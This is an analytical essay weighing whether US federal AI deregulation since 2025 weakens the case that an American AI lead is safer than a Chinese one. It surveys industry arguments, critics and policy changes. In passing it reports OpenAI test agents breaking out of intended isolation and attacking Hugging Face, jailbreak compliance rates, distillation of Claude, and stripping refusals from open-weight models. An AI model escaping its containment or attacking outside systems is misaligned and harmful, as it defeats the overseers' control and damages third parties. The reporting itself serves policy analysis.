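# Whether US deregulatory AI policy undercuts claims that American AI leadership is safer

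## What does it mean to call American AI leadership safer?

People who call American AI leadership safer mean that the world faces less risk if US rather than Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems first and stay ahead. Companies, officials and some writers on AI safety make this claim, and it is used to argue for denying China advanced chips. Since January 2025, the US federal government has withdrawn AI safety rules, said its aim is dominance, and tried to displace state AI laws with federal law, which is called preemption. In 2026 it added voluntary testing and pledges. Whether that record undercuts the claim depends a good deal on what "leadership" and "safer" mean.

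### Frontier models and the lead

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because training computation is easier to measure than capability, US laws often use it to identify these models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it is a rough proxy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train and OpenAI's GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10^25, though it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. By these estimates, GPT-5 falls below the threshold, yet it scored 150 on Epoch's combined index of capabilities, compared with 139 for Grok 3.

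An AI lead is the time by which one country's best systems are ahead of another's, usually measured in months. To estimate it, testers score a new model on a set of tasks and then look up when the other country's best model first did as well. On Epoch's index, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. In an evaluation from April, CAISI (2026) estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company released in June, was about level overall with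 OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. At hacking tasks, it was level with an American model only four months old.

The gap between American and Chinese models depends a lot on the test. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 got 91.4% right and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 95.5%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 78%. Results for Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, also varied by test. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, British and American government testers found it significantly below the most recent models at cyber tasks.

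The comparison is with China because no other rival is as close. Medium 3, which the French developer Mistral released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's index, while OpenAI's o3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, both released a month earlier, scored about 147 and 139. Which country leads depends on the measure. TIME attributes the American position to control of chips and a larger share of top talent, and names energy as the input where China has the advantage. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, but reports that China files about 70% of the world's AI patents and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. The safety argument mostly concerns the gap between the best models, because that gap determines which country encounters dangerous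 capabilities first.

### Two meanings of "safer"

Accident risk is the risk that an AI system causes serious harm its developers did not intend, including by acting against their instructions. One source is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a recent case. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

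Developers can lower accident risk through fairly mundane steps, such as testing models before release, securing them, reporting incidents promptly and delaying a launch when the tests look bad. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework that explains which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Misuse by criminals belongs under this heading too, because developers do not intend it and the same precautions reduce it. American models have had a measurable advantage here. NIST (2025), the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's refusals), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. Newer Chinese models do better in some areas. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most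 malicious cyber requests even under a jailbreak, but that it never refused in ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and remove its refusals altogether.

Abuse of power is the deliberate use of AI by a government, company or faction to repress, coerce or escape accountability. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. Some of their users had tried to analyse datasets for large-scale surveillance, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that in one case they wanted to design a social media spying tool that they said was for Chinese security services. A more reliable model would have served these users better, so most precautions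 against accidents do little to stop them. A government with such plans is restrained by courts that can rule against it, elections it can lose, a press that can expose it, and legal limits on how its agencies may use AI.

Those restraints protect some people more than others. The discussion thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, on a forum popular with AI safety researchers, began when a poster who was neither American nor Chinese asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under either country's AI. Americans can vote out a government that spies on them, but a foreigner spied on by the same government has no vote and usually has a weaker claim in court.

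The two risks combine when a government gets hold of a model that its developer never meant it to have. The clearest example would be a secret police force running a stolen frontier model, but the nearest documented case involved no theft. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, whose users were debugging code and writing sales pitches for a social media monitoring tool that ran on other companies' models. *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool* (Metz, 2025) reports that a Chinese security operation built the tool to gather real-time reports on anti-Chinese posts in Western countries, apparently on top of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average since January 2026, so security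 services seldom have to wait long for a comparable open-weight model.

Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one, is closer to theft. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic warned that copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could end up in military, intelligence and mass-surveillance systems. This is a forecast, and Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping the copying, identifies no such system. More concretely, it reports that some of DeepSeek's prompts had Claude write censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which it believes was probably meant to train DeepSeek's models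 to steer conversations away from those subjects.

Because different things drive the two risks, a country can do well on one and badly on the other.

| | Strong limits on those in power | Weak limits on those in power |
|---|---|---|
| Careful with AI systems | Careful democracy: fewer accidents, less abuse | Careful autocracy: fewer accidents, more abuse. The state insists on testing and security, then uses well-behaved models to watch its critics |
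| Careless with AI systems | Careless democracy: more accidents, less abuse. Companies release models too early, but courts and voters check how officials use them | Careless autocracy: more accidents, more abuse |

Neither country fits any of these types exactly, but a careful autocracy is a real possibility. In 2025 the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, described China as centralised and strict on safety while flexible on innovation, and placed the United States outside an emerging international consensus on AI safety that China supported.

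The rows and columns also affect each other. One commenter in the forum thread argued that censorship makes accidents more likely, because a state that controls the media can hide warning signs and reckless decisions from everyone who might learn from them. Another replied that leading AI companies publish little wherever they are, so both countries are about equally opaque. The Hugging Face attack gives the first commenter some support, because OpenAI let outside investigators work on its premises for six days and they published their findings, although the company kept the right to redact non-public information. The influence can also run the other way, since a government with the power to halt any unsafe release also has the power to commandeer the model.

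A further comment in the thread argued that before asking what a country's leaders would do with a very powerful AI that obeys them, one has to ask whether that country's companies are likely to build one that obeys anybody. If the answer is no in both countries, the difference between their political systems matters much less.

### Safer than what?

People who call American AI leadership safer mean that it is safer than a Chinese lead, and safer than a close race in which neither side dares to pause. It could be safer than both without being safe, so they can concede a great deal about American failings and still be right.

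Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious AI disaster is 10% under an American lead, 15% in a close race and 20% under a Chinese lead. If lax American policy raises the first figure to 14%, an American lead is still the safest outcome, but only by one percentage point over a close race. At 17%, an American lead is safer than a Chinese lead but no longer safer than a close race. Suppose American laxity also leads Chinese developers to cut corners, raising the danger under a Chinese lead from 20% to 25%. The comparison with China then looks better for the United States, although the world is more dangerous than before. Lax American policy therefore weakens the claim only if it makes an American lead less safe relative to the alternatives, and it can increase the danger without doing so.

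Accidents and abuse also need separate assessments. Someone could consistently think that an American lead is much better than a Chinese one on abuse but no better on accidents.

The practical choice is usually about how long the United States would lead, rather than which country would lead. In the forum thread, a commenter suggested that decision-makers more often choose between China building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) six to 12 months after the United States and China doing so after three to six months. The estimates of a four-to-eight-month gap for 2026 models overlap both ranges. Policymakers therefore often have to judge how much a few extra months would matter, and who would use them for what.

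### Three ways policy could matter

Withdrawing a safety rule can matter to the comparison in three ways: it can directly cause risk, provide evidence of how the country would use a lead, or change the race itself. Assessing each of these requires different facts.

Deregulation can directly raise the risk of accidents if companies stop testing their models once a rule no longer requires it. Stimson Center's *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term* (March 2025) warned that sacrificing safety for speed would make mishaps more likely. But it also judged that the new administration was targeting diversity provisions, not engineering safety. If that is right, the repeals would have done little direct damage. The direct effect depends on whether developers test less, secure their models less well or release them sooner than they would have under the old rules.

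Much of the case for a lead rests on the lead-time argument, which says that a country or company well ahead of its rivals has room to slow down for safety and will do so. Some of the best evidence available on whether the US would slow down is what its government does now and how its officials talk. Repealing a rule can therefore be informative even if the rule was useless. Dominance framing, which describes AI as a race whose goal is lasting superiority over other countries, gives a reason to doubt that officials would use a lead to be cautious. But the claim that American leadership is safer is about the country, not just the current administration. Much federal AI policy takes the form of executive orders, which are presidential instructions to agencies that a later president can revoke without Congress. How much weight the current record deserves depends on policy reversibility, meaning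 how easily and quickly elections, legislatures and courts can correct a policy.

Policy also affects the AI race, and a government can loosen safety rules at home and lengthen its lead abroad in the same year. Washington loosened some of its controls on selling advanced chips to China in 2025, then tightened Chinese access to computing power in late 2026. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses licence requirements to restrict Chinese companies' use of large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Z.ai had already fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American companies had become better at blocking distillation, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expected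 the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost its overseas computing power entirely.

Sources disagree about how much of the gap such measures can restore. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) describes distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. A US official called it the main reason Chinese models had caught up, according to a Reuters investigation in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was one factor among several, alongside the developers' own advances in engineering, algorithms and data. If the official is right, blocking distillation should widen the lead again regardless of US safety rules.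 If the other two are right, the lead may stay at a few months or shrink, and the claim that American leadership is safer would then depend on what Americans would do with a short lead.

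## Who argues that an American lead is safer, and on what grounds?

The case for an American lead took its present form in 2024, in three texts by people from the AI industry. The first was *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, released in June. In one chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he argued that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would give the country that had it a military advantage as lopsided as the American-led coalition's over Iraq in 1991. He also argued that it could make a dictatorship permanent, because robots programmed to obey could replace the soldiers and police who might refuse a dictator's orders or turn on him.

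Aschenbrenner favored an American lead partly because he trusts political systems that can experiment and correct their mistakes. He wrote that he doesn't know what the right values are, and he did not rest his case on American values being better. He also argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months to check that its AI systems were under control, while a country two months ahead could not. He considered an early treaty with China fanciful because either side could secretly break it and win. He wanted to wait until China could see that it had lost, then offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules.

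Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a simpler case in The Washington Post that July. According to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024), Altman wrote that there was "no third option" between a world in which the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI and one in which authoritarian governments use it to cement their power. He asked for better security, many more data centres and power plants, a policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms for developing and deploying AI. Nearly all of this concerns abuse of power, and only the norms bear much on accidents. Altman told Axios (2024) that the federal and state governments needed to act more urgently. But GZERO Media, in *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, detected an undertone that the government should trust the industry to regulate itself.

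In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, since it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear advantage, perhaps only temporary, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until even its adversaries preferred joining to competing. Amodei admitted that this would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to share.

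All three wrote before January 2025, so they did not have to square their case with the federal policy that followed.

### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic could take US deregulatory policy into account when it published *2028* (2026), the most detailed recent version of the argument for an American lead. It came out on May 14, while President Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating export controls. The Decoder, in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* (2026), thought the timing was deliberate.

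Anthropic expects transformative AI to have arrived by 2028, and it sees limited access to advanced chips as China's main obstacle to reaching the frontier. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says Chinese developers have stayed close anyway by smuggling chips, using American chips in data centres outside China, and distilling American models. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed off these routes.

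In its first scenario for 2028, they have done so. China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for capabilities that American companies release in 2028. Most of the world runs on American AI, and defenders use it to fix weaknesses in their software before Chinese hackers can exploit them. The lead sustains itself by attracting allies, who enlarge both the market for American AI and the coalition that sets global norms. It also gives Washington leverage to bring Beijing into safety talks.

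In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and the Chinese state adopts them faster than its rivals do. Its hackers get into more critical infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere, and cheap Chinese models running in Huawei and Alibaba data centres win much of the market in the developing world.

In 2026, testers estimated that new Chinese models were four to eight months behind American ones, roughly the gap of "only a few months" that Anthropic describes in its bad scenario. Judged by the models alone, the world is therefore already close to that scenario. Reaching the good one would require a much longer American lead, but most talk of "keeping" the lead suggests that maintaining the current one would be enough.

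Anthropic thinks the longer lead is safer for several reasons. On abuse, it argues that the need for human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that AI may remove that limit. It adds that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and chain together software vulnerabilities by itself, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access. On accidents, it argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent testing, and that Chinese companies already take less care than American ones.

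The paper also claims that the political system in which the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules and norms for the technology everywhere. This is its broadest claim, and Anthropic offers little evidence for it beyond the self-sustaining cycle in the first scenario. If the cycle works as described, it would spread whatever approach the United States takes, so the stronger this part of the argument is, the more it depends on American domestic policy. An American approach with few rules would mean few rules for the rest of the world as well.

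Yet Anthropic hardly discusses domestic policy. Its three requests to policymakers are to tighten chip controls, deter distillation and promote exports of American AI. It praises the Trump administration's work on exports but does not mention the administration's withdrawal of safety rules or its attempts to override state laws. Its closest reference to domestic policy is a warning that governments in a close race might hesitate to adopt policies that encourage responsible AI, for fear of falling behind. It says a longer lead would avert this danger, although Washington had already been withdrawing safety rules for more than a year.

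Anthropic publishes its proposals for governing the most powerful models as a separate framework. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding federal rules modelled on aviation, under which the government could block the release of a model that failed its safety tests. His January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), ranked democracies with advanced AI second, behind the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors most likely to use AI to seize or entrench power. He warned that because AI tools need so few people to run them, a government could use them to get around the usual safeguards, some of which were already eroding in some democracies. He thought the US government could probably record conversations in public places on a massive scale without violating the Constitution, and that AI could turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties.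 He wanted new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent this.

So Amodei accepts that the safety of an American lead depends on how the United States behaves, but Anthropic did not include that condition in the paper it addressed to Washington during the export-control debate.

### The argument in eight premises

Together, these texts support the conclusion that the world is safer if the United States leads by a year or two. The argument needs roughly the following premises, some of which its supporters state and some of which they assume.

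| | Premise | Risk | What it assumes about the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI will soon be able to shift the balance of power between countries and replace the people who enforce repression | Abuse | Nothing |
| 2 | The Chinese Communist Party would use a lead, or near-parity, to repress and coerce | Abuse | Nothing |
| 3 | The US government would abuse the same systems less | Abuse | Elections, courts and legal limits go on restraining officials |
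| 4 | American developers are more careful than Chinese ones | Accidents | Federal policy does not wear that care away |
| 5 | A close race makes companies and governments neglect safety | Accidents | Nothing |
| 6 | With a long lead, the United States would spend some of the time on safety | Accidents | Officials require caution, or at least leave room for it |
| 7 | The country that builds the best AI shapes the rules elsewhere | Both | American rules are worth copying |
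| 8 | Controls on chips and distillation can produce a long lead | Both | Washington enforces them consistently |

Anthropic argues most strongly for the premises about China and about chips. It says least about whether American officials would restrain themselves, use the lead to improve safety or write rules worth copying, although the federal record since January 2025 bears most directly on those premises. Washington can also satisfy the premise about chips without satisfying the others. For example, the Commerce Department's rule on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres narrowed one of the loopholes Anthropic had complained about, but it did not settle how American companies or agencies would use any extra months of lead.

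### A case from the long-term future

Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, back an American lead on different grounds. They give great weight to the very long-term future, and the case that follows from this starts with some surprising concessions to China. A party that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to fear dissent, so it might repress people less than it does now. The average person in a future run from Beijing might live fairly well. (This is speculative, and authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed once they felt secure.)

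Such a future would probably lack moral progress. People who hold this view say that concern for peasants, women, minorities and animals grew mostly in societies where people could argue for unpopular ideas, and that a society that keeps arguing is more likely to discover what it is still getting wrong. They attribute the difference to the Communist Party rather than to Chinese culture, since Taiwan shares much of that culture and is far more liberal.

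Under the same argument, a Chinese lead would also raise the risk of misalignment. Most research on how advanced AI could escape human control has come from the West. And because the United States is ahead now, a Chinese lead would probably be narrow, with both countries racing. An American lead could be long enough to allow a slowdown at the crucial moment, but the argument leaves open whether the United States would slow down. China might have one advantage, because a state-run project would face less competition at home. The effect on the risk of war is even less clear, because a country far behind might give up or might attack out of desperation.

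Pluralism is a better reason than national loyalty to prefer an American lead, and it applies to foreigners too. But it supports an American lead only while the United States stays pluralist, and advanced AI could concentrate power there as well. On accidents, the case shows only that the United States would have an opportunity to be careful, and premise 6 requires more than that.

### What the critics dispute

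Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered Anthropic about two weeks after its paper came out, in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He objected first that Anthropic offers a false choice between two futures. China could keep pace in AI without authoritarian repression taking hold around the world, just as the spread of the internet failed to bring democracy to China, Russia or Iran. AI also doesn't divide neatly into an American and a Chinese system. The American company Perplexity has offered its subscribers the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and before that a version of DeepSeek's R1 retrained to remove its censorship.

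Anthropic's paper has no scenario in which the US holds a long lead under a government that neither slows down for safety nor accepts limits on its own use of AI. Its good scenario combines a long lead with good conduct, and its bad scenario combines a short lead with Chinese abuse, so readers cannot tell how much of the benefit comes from the lead itself.

Ding's other main objection is that powerful technologies spread slowly. Anthropic claims that a government can put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years". Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. China has also been slow to adopt some technologies it makes well. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, a lead of a few months matters less, and the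 drawbacks of chip controls matter more. China would have time to build its own chip industry, and the controls would already have damaged any cooperation on safety.

This argument is persuasive for armies and whole economies, but much less so for hacking, where a model can be useful as soon as it is finished. Anthropic reports that with Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Ding replies that the same project showed that many of their systems were already fairly well defended, but he grants that the worry about the Chinese government getting first access to such a model has some merit. Slow adoption also gives little protection against accidents, which can happen during testing, as when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

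Ding is less convincing when he mocks forecasts of transformative AI for always being two years away. Amodei's date had moved from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and a delay of a year or two is poor evidence that transformative AI is decades away. One reader of the newsletter complained that Ding barely considers whether AI could speed up its own development. Ding also doubts that a large American lead produces safer outcomes, which would undercut premises 5 and 6. He does not deny that China uses AI for surveillance, and says people should worry about it. His critique therefore makes the comparison on abuse less urgent but mostly does not refute it.

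Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, thinks supporters of the argument underestimate how dangerous AI will be, whereas Ding thinks they overestimate how soon it will matter. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Tegmark called Amodei's entente a "suicide race". He argued that if the West races, China will too, and both will cut corners. Because developers are closer to building artificial general intelligence than to knowing how to control it, he argued, everyone will lose no matter who finishes first. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply to *Situational Awareness*, adds that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner feared more likely.

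Tegmark instead proposes that each country adopt binding safety standards out of self-interest, as countries already do for medicines and aircraft. These standards would allow AI tools that people can control, but hold back artificial general intelligence until its developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe. The United States and China could then harmonise their rules and press other countries to follow.

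Tegmark's objection is decisive if nobody can control the systems that the race produces. If developers do learn to control them, the objection is much weaker, and it matters again who gives the orders. A commenter on the essay considered this the central question, and suspected that Amodei thinks permanent authoritarianism is much more likely than a loss of control. Lax federal policy is awkward for both men, because Amodei needs an American government that uses its lead well and Tegmark needs one that sets standards without waiting for China.

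The forum thread *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* questions premise 3. The poster complained that Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner seem to take it as given that a US government AI would be better, and asked whether anyone had written a justification. Some replies argued that the United States has courts, a free press and non-profit groups that might stop somebody from using an early AGI to concentrate power, and that its voters can change course every four years. A dissenter expected China to share the wealth from AI more equally, but another commenter answered that Xi Jinping opposes what he calls "welfarism" and tells young people to endure hardship.

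These replies support the assumption with an argument about particular institutions. One defender of the United States conceded that Trump was trying to degrade the rule of law and the checks on his power, but still thought America had much more of both than China. That may well be right, but because it is a claim about how much restraint remains, it has to be checked again as the institutions change.

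### Who gains from the argument

Companies that call for American leadership tend to favour the version that suits their business. Altman wants more data centres and wider exports of American AI, and The Next Web pointed out in *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* that the friendly countries he wants to supply are also OpenAI's potential customers. Anthropic would gain from rules that make its models harder to copy and keep chips from its Chinese competitors. Aschenbrenner also has money at stake. According to Lawfare, he was raising an investment fund around his thesis when he published it, and Aalborg University puts the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion.

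These interests don't make their arguments wrong. Amodei wants the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, which would bind his own company, although a large developer can more easily afford testing than a small one. But the interests are a reason to rely more on the parts of the argument that outsiders can check, such as government tests of Chinese models, and to be more wary of forecasts about what a grateful world would do with American AI.

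They also help explain why American leadership can be used to justify opposite policies. Anthropic counts open-weight releases among the dangers of Chinese AI. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. In July 2026, amid talk in Washington of banning such models, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged the government not to restrict them. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies signed it, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, but that Anthropic did not.

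## What has the federal government removed, kept and added since January 2025?

The case for an American lead assumes that federal policy won't reduce the care American developers take, and that officials will require caution during a long lead, or at least allow it. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the main federal measure on frontier models was an executive order Joe Biden had signed 15 months earlier.

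### What Biden's order required

The core of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was a reporting requirement. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents make demands of private industry for national defence, to direct the Commerce Department to collect information from any company developing or planning to develop a powerful "dual-use" model. Companies had to disclose what they were training, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected the training process and the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what they had done to address those flaws.

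The definition of a dual-use model covered models that could help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, automate hacking, or evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", so it included misalignment from the start. Until Commerce wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and capacity.

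The reporting duty was binding, but the order gave nobody the power to stop a release, so a company could report an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Until NIST wrote the required guidance for red-team tests, companies only had to share the results of tests they had chosen to run. The reports went to the government, not to the public.

Commerce proposed turning the duty into a regulation in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Under the proposal, companies would report every quarter on their plans for the following six months, according to the law firm Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office.

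Biden had also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to notify the government when a foreigner used their computers to train a large model that could help with hacking. Commerce's November 2026 rule on overseas data centres deals with part of the same problem.

The order's provisions on abuse of power were weaker. Its principles on civil rights, privacy and federal agencies' use of AI were mostly instructions from the government to itself.

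### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, which canceled many of Biden's orders at once. He confirmed the revocation in a letter to the Speaker, published in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025).

Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which required three White House advisers to review every policy, rule and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American AI dominance, as far as the law allowed, and grant exemptions until those changes were complete. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan, and gave the budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The word "safe" appears once in the text, in the title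 of Biden's order.

The revocation ended the government's power to require companies to give advance notice of training runs and to report how they protected their model weights. It did not remove any duty to test or any power to block a release, because neither had existed. Losing information about how companies protect their weights should bother even people who care only about staying ahead, because a rival that steals a frontier model catches up without having to build one.

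Some of the earlier work could survive, because agencies only had to undo what conflicted with the new policy. The Stimson Center, which thought diversity rules were the real target, predicted in March 2025 that Trump would restore part of Biden's order. Fifteen months later, he brought back a federal role in checking new models, but made the checks voluntary.

### A new name for the testing office

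The federal government kept its AI testing body but changed its name and mission. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

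CAISI was to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). It was also to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and resist burdensome regulation abroad. It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as the industry's main point of contact in government for testing.

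Lutnick's examples did not include loss of human control, which Biden's order had named. The word "demonstrable" may explain the omission, since in mid-2025 most of the evidence for that danger came from experiments. A year later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which made the danger about as demonstrable as any of the risks Lutnick listed.

The new name did not stop the testing: CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models came after it.

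### The action plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan is mostly about speed. *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, by the law firm Paul Hastings, lists removing "onerous regulations" first among the plan's measures for accelerating innovation, but the same list includes building an "AI evaluations ecosystem". The plan also recommended that CAISI and developers test frontier models together for national security risks, and it called for research into how models work internally and how people can keep control of them.

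The action plan was stricter than Biden's order in one area, synthetic DNA. Biden's order told agencies that fund biology research to make sure their grantees bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences, but a supplier could simply attest that it did so. The action plan called for real enforcement of the screening requirement.

Still, the plan assigns tasks to federal agencies and did not require developers to do anything differently. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector.

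Trump did set enforceable terms for AI companies that month, in an order on "woke AI". Companies that sell language models to federal agencies may not manipulate the models' answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, and agencies can enforce this through their purchasing. Morrison Foerster's *A Call to Action* describes the apparent purpose as using federal money to both reward and punish companies. The order does not address accidents. If it affects abuse of power at all, it does so by giving officials a little more influence over what models tell people.

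### Testing before release

Federal testing expanded in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, which it had renegotiated to reflect the Trump administration's priorities (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Testing these versions shows what a model could do for someone who had stolen or jailbroken it.

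Four weeks later Trump signed an order on testing. He had called off the signing of a nearly identical draft in May, hours before the ceremony. The immediate worry was hacking by new models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank (*Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, 2026).

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, dated June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

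1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask whether its model is covered and, if it is, may give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get it.
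4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can fix their software early.

Under the text, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the company releases it to trusted partners. People, including Sheehan, often describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but the government might have the model for longer than that before the public gets it. The 30 days are also a maximum, so a company could comply by handing over its model for only a few hours.

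The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former White House AI adviser, had secured the shorter window and kept the process voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

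The order includes no steps for responding to a bad result. Agencies may share their assessments with developers, but nobody has to delay the release or fix the model, and the order bars using this process to create any mandatory licence or preclearance. Some officials had earlier talked about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. The order also covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers, or at helping someone make a pathogen, would not qualify.

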